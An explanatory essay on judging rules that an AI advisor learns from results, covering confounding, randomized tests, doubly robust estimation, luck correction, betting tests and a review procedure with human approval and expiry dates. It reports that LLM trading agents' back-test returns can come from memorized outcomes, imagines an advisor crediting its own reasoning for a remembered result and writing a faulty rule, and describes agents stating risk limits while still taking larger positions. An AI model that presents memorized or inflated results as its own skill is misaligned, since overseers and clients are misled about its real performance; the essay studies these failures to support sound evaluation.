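Better instructions can stop a system from writing some bad rules, but someone still has to decide whether a rule that looks reasonable should govern advice to people. This decision is harder than choosing an export tool because an AI advisor learns less from each case.

### Why advice is hard to learn from

The export system makes the decision itself, handles much the same file every night and gets the result within minutes, while an advisor only recommends. If a customer follows the advice and loses money, nobody sees how the customer would have done otherwise, which statisticians call the missing counterfactual. Customers also differ in their circumstances and decide for themselves whether to follow the advice.

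The results of advice can take years to arrive, and the bad ones may come first. A borrower can default on a five-year loan in the second month but normally finishes repaying it only in the fifth year. Counting results as they arrive will therefore make an advisor's loan advice look worse than it is. The advisor should count only loans issued at least a fixed time ago.

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) compared a language model's advice about 800 university students with a rule that used their final results. On day 56 of the course, the rule classed 70.1% of the students as needing no help, while GPT-4o recommended some action for 73%. Atkinson, who is developing an alternative system, calls this intervention bias. But the final results cannot show what the advice would have changed. Some students who failed might have failed even with a tutor, and a tutor might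 have helped some who passed do better.

Comparing people who followed the advice with people who did not can be worse than having no evidence. Suppose an advisor recommends an ineffective food supplement to 1,000 clients, 600 healthy and 400 frail, and the healthy clients are more likely to take it.

| Clients | Stayed well after following the advice | Stayed well without following it |
|---|---|---|
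| Healthy | 432 of 480 (90%) | 108 of 120 (90%) |
| Frail | 40 of 80 (50%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| All | 472 of 560 (84%) | 268 of 440 (61%) |

The supplement makes no difference in either group, yet clients who took it did 23 points better overall. Data from more clients would not remove this gap, because it comes from which clients follow the advice. A useless investment tip would also appear to work if mostly rich clients followed it.

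### Random assignment and past records

The most reliable remedy is to choose at random who receives the advice:

effect of offering the advice = average result of people offered it − average result of people not offered it

Both averages must include everyone in the group, whether or not they followed the advice. In the example, 740 of the 1,000 clients offered the supplement (74%) stayed well, and about 74% of a similar group would have stayed well without the offer. The method depends on the draw being random, results being available for nearly everyone, and advice to one person not affecting another.

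Clients who ignore the advice make a real benefit harder to detect. If the supplement raised the chance of staying well by five points and only 56% of clients took it, offering it would raise the group's average chance by 2.8 points. By the earlier sample-size calculation, the advisor would need about 3,700 people in each group instead of about 1,100.

Random assignment is acceptable when people consent and nobody has good reason to think one option worse. Otherwise, the advisor may have to use past records. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for who followed the advice by giving more weight to the kinds of people who seldom did:

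average result if everyone followed = (1/n) × Σ (f × y / p)

Here n is the number of clients, and Σ sums over them. For each client, f is 1 if they followed the advice and 0 otherwise, y is the result (1 for staying well), and p is the probability that a client of this kind follows the advice. Healthy clients followed it 80% of the time and frail clients 20%, so the estimate is (432/0.8 + 40/0.2) / 1,000, or 74%. The same calculation for clients who did not follow the advice also gives 74%, so the apparent benefit disappears.

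Each frail client who took the supplement counts as five people, so the estimate is sensitive to a few results. If only 1% of frail clients had taken it, each would count as 100. If none had, no one could estimate its effect on frail clients from the records.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) combines these weights with a prediction, m, of each client's result if the client follows the advice:

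average result if everyone followed = (1/n) × Σ [m + f × (y − m) / p]

The method starts from the prediction and uses the clients who followed the advice to correct it. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. For the supplement, it gives these results:

| Probabilities of following | Predicted results | Estimate if everyone followed |
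|---|---|---|
| Correct | Ignore health (84% for everyone) | 74% |
| Ignore health (56% for everyone) | Correct | 74% |
| Ignore health | Ignore health | 84% |

The last row shows the main weakness, which is that both methods assume the records contain everything that affected both the choice and the result. If the records don't include health, both parts will usually be wrong, and the estimate is no better than the raw comparison.

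*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) reports that combining the probabilities of past choices with a prediction model can substantially improve on existing methods. The probabilities are easiest to get right when a program made the past choices and logged the probability of each. An advisor can log the probability of each recommendation, but it must still estimate how likely clients were to follow it. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) extends the method to estimated probabilities. With enough data, its estimate approaches the right answer if either the probability model or the prediction model is correct.

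### Removing luck from the results

Even a fair comparison can be too noisy to use. One way to reduce the noise is to compare each case with similar cases that had the same luck:

excess result = result of the advised case − average result of similar cases over the same period

If a storm delays every delivery in a region, a supplier's late delivery is no reason to avoid that supplier. Comparing a result with other cases in this way assumes that those cases faced the same events and that the advice did not affect them.

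The choice of comparison can change whether a rule appears to work. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) examined how 56 large US stocks did after different kinds of news. Of 88 combinations of news and holding period, 14 showed unusual returns compared with a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Only four did when compared with the average of the same 56 stocks on the same days, which is about what chance would produce. The stocks belonged to companies that are large today, so they had beaten the index whatever the news.

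Another approach is to subtract the estimated effect of known chance events. Researchers developed it for poker, where good cards can hide bad play:

adjusted result = result + Σ (average value of the possible events − value of the event that happened)

Suppose a player has a one-in-four chance of a good hand. Someone estimates in advance that a good hand is worth 8 chips and a bad one −2, so the average hand is worth 0.5. A player who gets a good hand and wins 10 chips has an adjusted result of 10 + (0.5 − 8) = 2.5. A player who gets a bad hand and loses one chip has an adjusted result of −1 + (0.5 + 2) = 1.5, so the two played almost equally well by this measure.

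The corrections average out to zero over many hands as long as the odds are right and the estimated values are fixed in advance. This holds even if the estimates are poor, though the corrections then remove less of the luck.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to the random choices of any player whose strategy is known, and averaged over the other hands that player could have held. In a million games of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation of the results from 25.96 chips to 21.29, while AIVAT reduced it to 8.10. With AIVAT, a match would need about a tenth as many hands to reach the same conclusion as with uncorrected results. In one experiment, the poker program Pluribus lost chips overall against five humans, but AIVAT showed that it had played at a superhuman level.

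Researchers could also cheat by adjusting the estimated values after seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) adjusted them after seeing the Pluribus hands. They could make every player appear to have won by an enormous margin, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They could also produce overwhelming statistical evidence that a player had won, or that the same player had lost. They conclude that researchers must fix the values before seeing the results.

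An AI advisor can rarely use this method because nobody knows the odds of a strike or a market crash. In the export example, if a success is worth 1, a failure 0 and the odds of success are 84%, every call to Ellery has an adjusted result of 0.84 whether it worked or not. That is a fair score for the decision, but it would stay the same even if Ellery broke down for a month. The method is safest for events whose odds come from somewhere other than the results under review, such as a random draw by the advisor's own software.

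### Tests that allow continual checking

An advisor's developers will want to check the results as they arrive. A betting test allows for repeated checks, unlike an ordinary 5% test. The tester starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets against the claim that the new rule is no better than the old one. The bets must be fair or unfavourable if that claim is true, so a large gain is evidence against it.

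Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, explain the mathematics, in which the growing fortune is an example of an e-process. By a result called Ville's inequality,

probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/α, if the claim is true ≤ α

For a 5% error rate, α is 0.05 and the tester can stop whenever the fortune reaches 20. The 5% limit holds no matter how many times the tester checks the results.

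Suppose the export system tests the claim that Ellery is no better than Zanric by running both tools on copies of the same file each night. Nights when both work or both fail do not count, which also removes shared bad luck such as a network failure. On the other nights, the tester bets half the fortune on Ellery, so the fortune is multiplied by 1.5 if only Ellery worked and by 0.5 if only Zanric did. If the tools are equally good, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1, and the tester cannot expect to gain.

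If only Ellery works on the first three nights that count, the fortune rises to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.38. If only Zanric works on the fourth, it falls to 1.69. The table shows how many nights Ellery has to win for the fortune to reach 20.

| Nights when only Zanric worked | Nights when only Ellery worked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 |

If the tools succeed 84% and 60% of the time and fail independently, about 43% of nights would count and the test would take roughly 45 nights on average. This is close to the 51 runs per tool from the fixed calculation, but the tester can check the results every morning. To test advice, pairs of similar clients could replace the two copies of the file, with a random draw deciding which client in each pair gets the new advice.

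The tester has to choose each bet before seeing the result and cannot count the streak of successes that suggested the test. Testing many rules also brings back the winner's curse. Dividing the 5% equally among 30 rules would raise the required fortune from 20 to 600.

Sadhuka and colleagues used a related test to stop AI agents partway through runs that were likely to fail. Across six datasets and three agents, the test controlled false alarms better than the alternatives. Because they had to estimate the odds from earlier runs, the limit of 1/α was no longer exact, so they used additional runs to set a safe threshold. Their results support continual testing of agents, but they did not test rules for advice.

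### Trading agents after their training data ended

Trading is a useful test for AI advisors because results arrive quickly and prices are public. Many language-model trading agents have reportedly earned high returns in back-tests, but the models' training data may have included what happened next.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading systems, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared the systems' results in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market rose by about the same amount. Returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above that of a safe investment by its variability, were 51% to 62% lower.

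This comparison doesn't prove that memory caused the whole fall, since a method can also stop working when the market changes. But when Li and colleagues altered important inputs, such as prices and news, 69% to 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same. They propose their own system as a solution, so they have an interest in showing that the others fail.

Wang's earnings study separates memory from market conditions more clearly. Agents traded before 598 company earnings announcements, once with the company's name and dates and once without them. With the name and dates, an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash earned an average of 0.326% per announcement on those made before its training data ended and lost 0.255% on later ones. Buying before every announcement also did much worse in 2026 than in 2020, so market conditions could explain part of the decline. But including the name and dates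 improved the agent's result by about 0.30 percentage points on the earlier announcements and worsened it by 0.22 on the later ones. Market conditions were the same in both versions, so memory is the more likely explanation for the earlier gain.

For three other models, the name changed the average result by no more than 0.07 points in either period. In another test, Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's stock symbol and the dates. The model predicted the direction of the price correctly 59.2% of the time before its training data ended and 53.3% afterwards. This fall could be due to chance, since there were only 137 later announcements, but the model also traded on 173 of the earlier announcements and none of the later ones.

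A larger set of back-tests found little skill in AI trading agents. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models through three periods of the US stock market, 91 runs in all. None had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The stocks the agents chose did about as well as randomly chosen stocks from the same industry on the same day.

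Live trading avoids the problem of memory because the outcomes have not happened yet. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed 3,505 agents that traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days. Only 16.2% finished with a profit, although a 2.3% fee on every trade made profits difficult. A later group of agents, trading mostly with imaginary money at live prices, made a profit on 41% of its trades, compared with 50% for human traders. These agents would have lost money even without fees.

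Some live results are better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports promising results from two months of live trading, including a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 for one agent on Tesla shares. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an agent that gained 13.51% on the same stock in about seven weeks of 2026, while the share price fell 14.7%.

Neither result is strong evidence of lasting skill. In Wang's back-tests, the 95% confidence interval for a Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide. Over seven weeks it would be about 11, so Fin-Analyst's ratio of 4.10 is compatible with no skill. The ratio of 6.47 is harder to attribute to luck alone, but it came from one of many combinations of agent, model and asset, and readers tend to notice the best one.

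*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) surveys the research and finds that memory inflates results by different amounts in different tasks. Developers also can't rely on the official date when a model's training data ended. Jia found that some models' usable knowledge stopped as much as eight months before that date. Starting a test after the official date would still have been safe for those models, but comparing results from before and after that date would put some months in the wrong group.

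A rule-learning system could base a rule on this illusion. If it reviewed a back-test in which it had remembered the outcome, it might credit its reading of the news instead and write a rule to trade that way in future. The rule would fail on trades whose outcomes the system couldn't remember.

### One rule from proposal to use

A careful procedure would combine these methods with the earlier remedies. Suppose an advisor recommends the supplier North to a customer with an urgent order, and the delivery is late. The system then drafts a rule to recommend a rival supplier, South, for urgent orders.

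The developer first retrieves the **decision record**, which the system made before the delivery. It shows that North had delivered 92% of similar orders on time and South 84%. For the **outcome-blind review**, a fresh session of the model reads the record without seeing the result and judges the recommendation sound. This excludes any rule that assumes the advisor chose badly.

The delay could still have revealed something new. If an investigation finds that North has closed its western warehouse, the system can propose a narrower rule with a stated scope: recommend South for urgent orders to western addresses while the warehouse is closed. The system should record the evidence and the number of cases behind the rule, so that in later sessions it does not mistake one delivery for a long record.

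The new rule is provisional. At first, the advisor might only log what it would have recommended under the rule, or show customers both suppliers and explain the uncertainty. Barton and colleagues similarly call a research finding "firm" only if it passes several checks, and "provisional" if it is narrower or depends on a choice they could not fully test. They also retracted three earlier results, including an apparent trading advantage that came from incorrect timestamps.

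To test the rule, the advisor could randomly assign western orders to North or South when customers agree and either supplier would be acceptable. It would compare deliveries from the same week and use a betting test to decide when to stop. A person responsible for the advice would then read both the rule and the evidence before approving or rejecting the rule.

Finally, the rule has an **expiry date**, perhaps six months away, or earlier if the warehouse reopens. The developer would need recent results to renew it. Without an expiry date, the advisor might never recommend North in the west again, and then no new results would show whether its deliveries had improved.

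| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Decision record | Indirect, from experiments on people's memory |
| Outcome-blind review | Indirect, from doctors' estimates and from hiding race and gender from models |
| Stated scope | A proposal; models often apply sound lessons too broadly |
| Provisional status | Partial; MemGuard holds back doubtful lessons, but nobody tested that feature alone |
| Test | Direct for the statistical methods, but not for rules written by an advisor |
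| Approval | Partial; a vote by two models rejected most incorrect lessons but also some correct ones |
| Expiry date | A proposal; old rules did harm in the public goods game when the payoffs changed |

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some steps may add little once the others are in place. It would also be too slow to use for every rule. A developer could use the full procedure only for advice about health, money or legal rights, and let a system change its export tool after checking the log.

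### Rare and severe harms

Waiting for many results is unacceptable when each bad result could be a death, and it can also take a very long time. If an advisor has handled 300 cases without a severe harm, the true rate of severe harm could still be as high as about 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a severe harm.

However, one rare event can be much stronger evidence than one ordinary failure. Suppose an advisor has just begun recommending a new drug dose. A severe reaction normally affects one patient in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the dose is wrong, which would raise the rate to one in 100. The reaction is 100 times as likely if the dose is wrong, so if one of the first patients has it, the chance that the dose is wrong rises from 1% to about 50%.

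Whether to pause the recommendation depends on the size of the harm as well. A simple test is to pause if

chance of a fault × extra risk if there is a fault × severity of the harm > cost of pausing

Suppose the reaction is 1,000 times as bad as delaying one patient's treatment, and count each delay as 1 unit of harm. Before the reaction, the left side is 0.01 × 0.0099 × 1,000, or about 0.1, so the advisor should continue. Afterwards it is about 5, so the advisor should pause. Choosing the dose may still have been a sound decision, because the reason to pause is information that became available only with the reaction.

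A severe result does not always justify a precaution. If a wrong dose would only double the risk to two in 10,000, the reaction would raise the chance of a fault from 1% to 2%, and the left side would be about 0.002. The advisor should also count the patients who had no reaction. If 10,000 people had already taken the dose, one reaction would be close to the normal rate, whereas the wrong dose would have caused about 100.

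Averages can hide severe harms. In the second group of agents that Barton and colleagues studied, the trading system automatically closed 205 of 6,400 mostly simulated positions because their losses had grown so large. These were 3.2% of the positions but accounted for 74% of the gross losses, so a developer who looked only at the typical trade would have missed the main danger. More than three-fifths of the forced closures came from one combination of settings that covered about 11% of all positions.

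Their findings also suggest that a written precaution may not be enough. The developers tried making agents state how far the price could move before a forced closure. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but did not take smaller positions. Forced closures were more common after such statements (5.8%) than without them (1.2%), probably because agents made the statements when they were already taking more risk. Barton and colleagues recommend putting the limit in the software that places the orders. A medical advisor could similarly have a program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, whatever the model writes.

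A pause can itself harm patients, since some may go without a treatment they need. It also stops new results, so the developer has to investigate the cause through laboratory tests, similar cases elsewhere and the records of patients who narrowly avoided harm. The pause should have a review date and a statement of what evidence would end it, so that a temporary precaution doesn't become a permanent rule based on one event.
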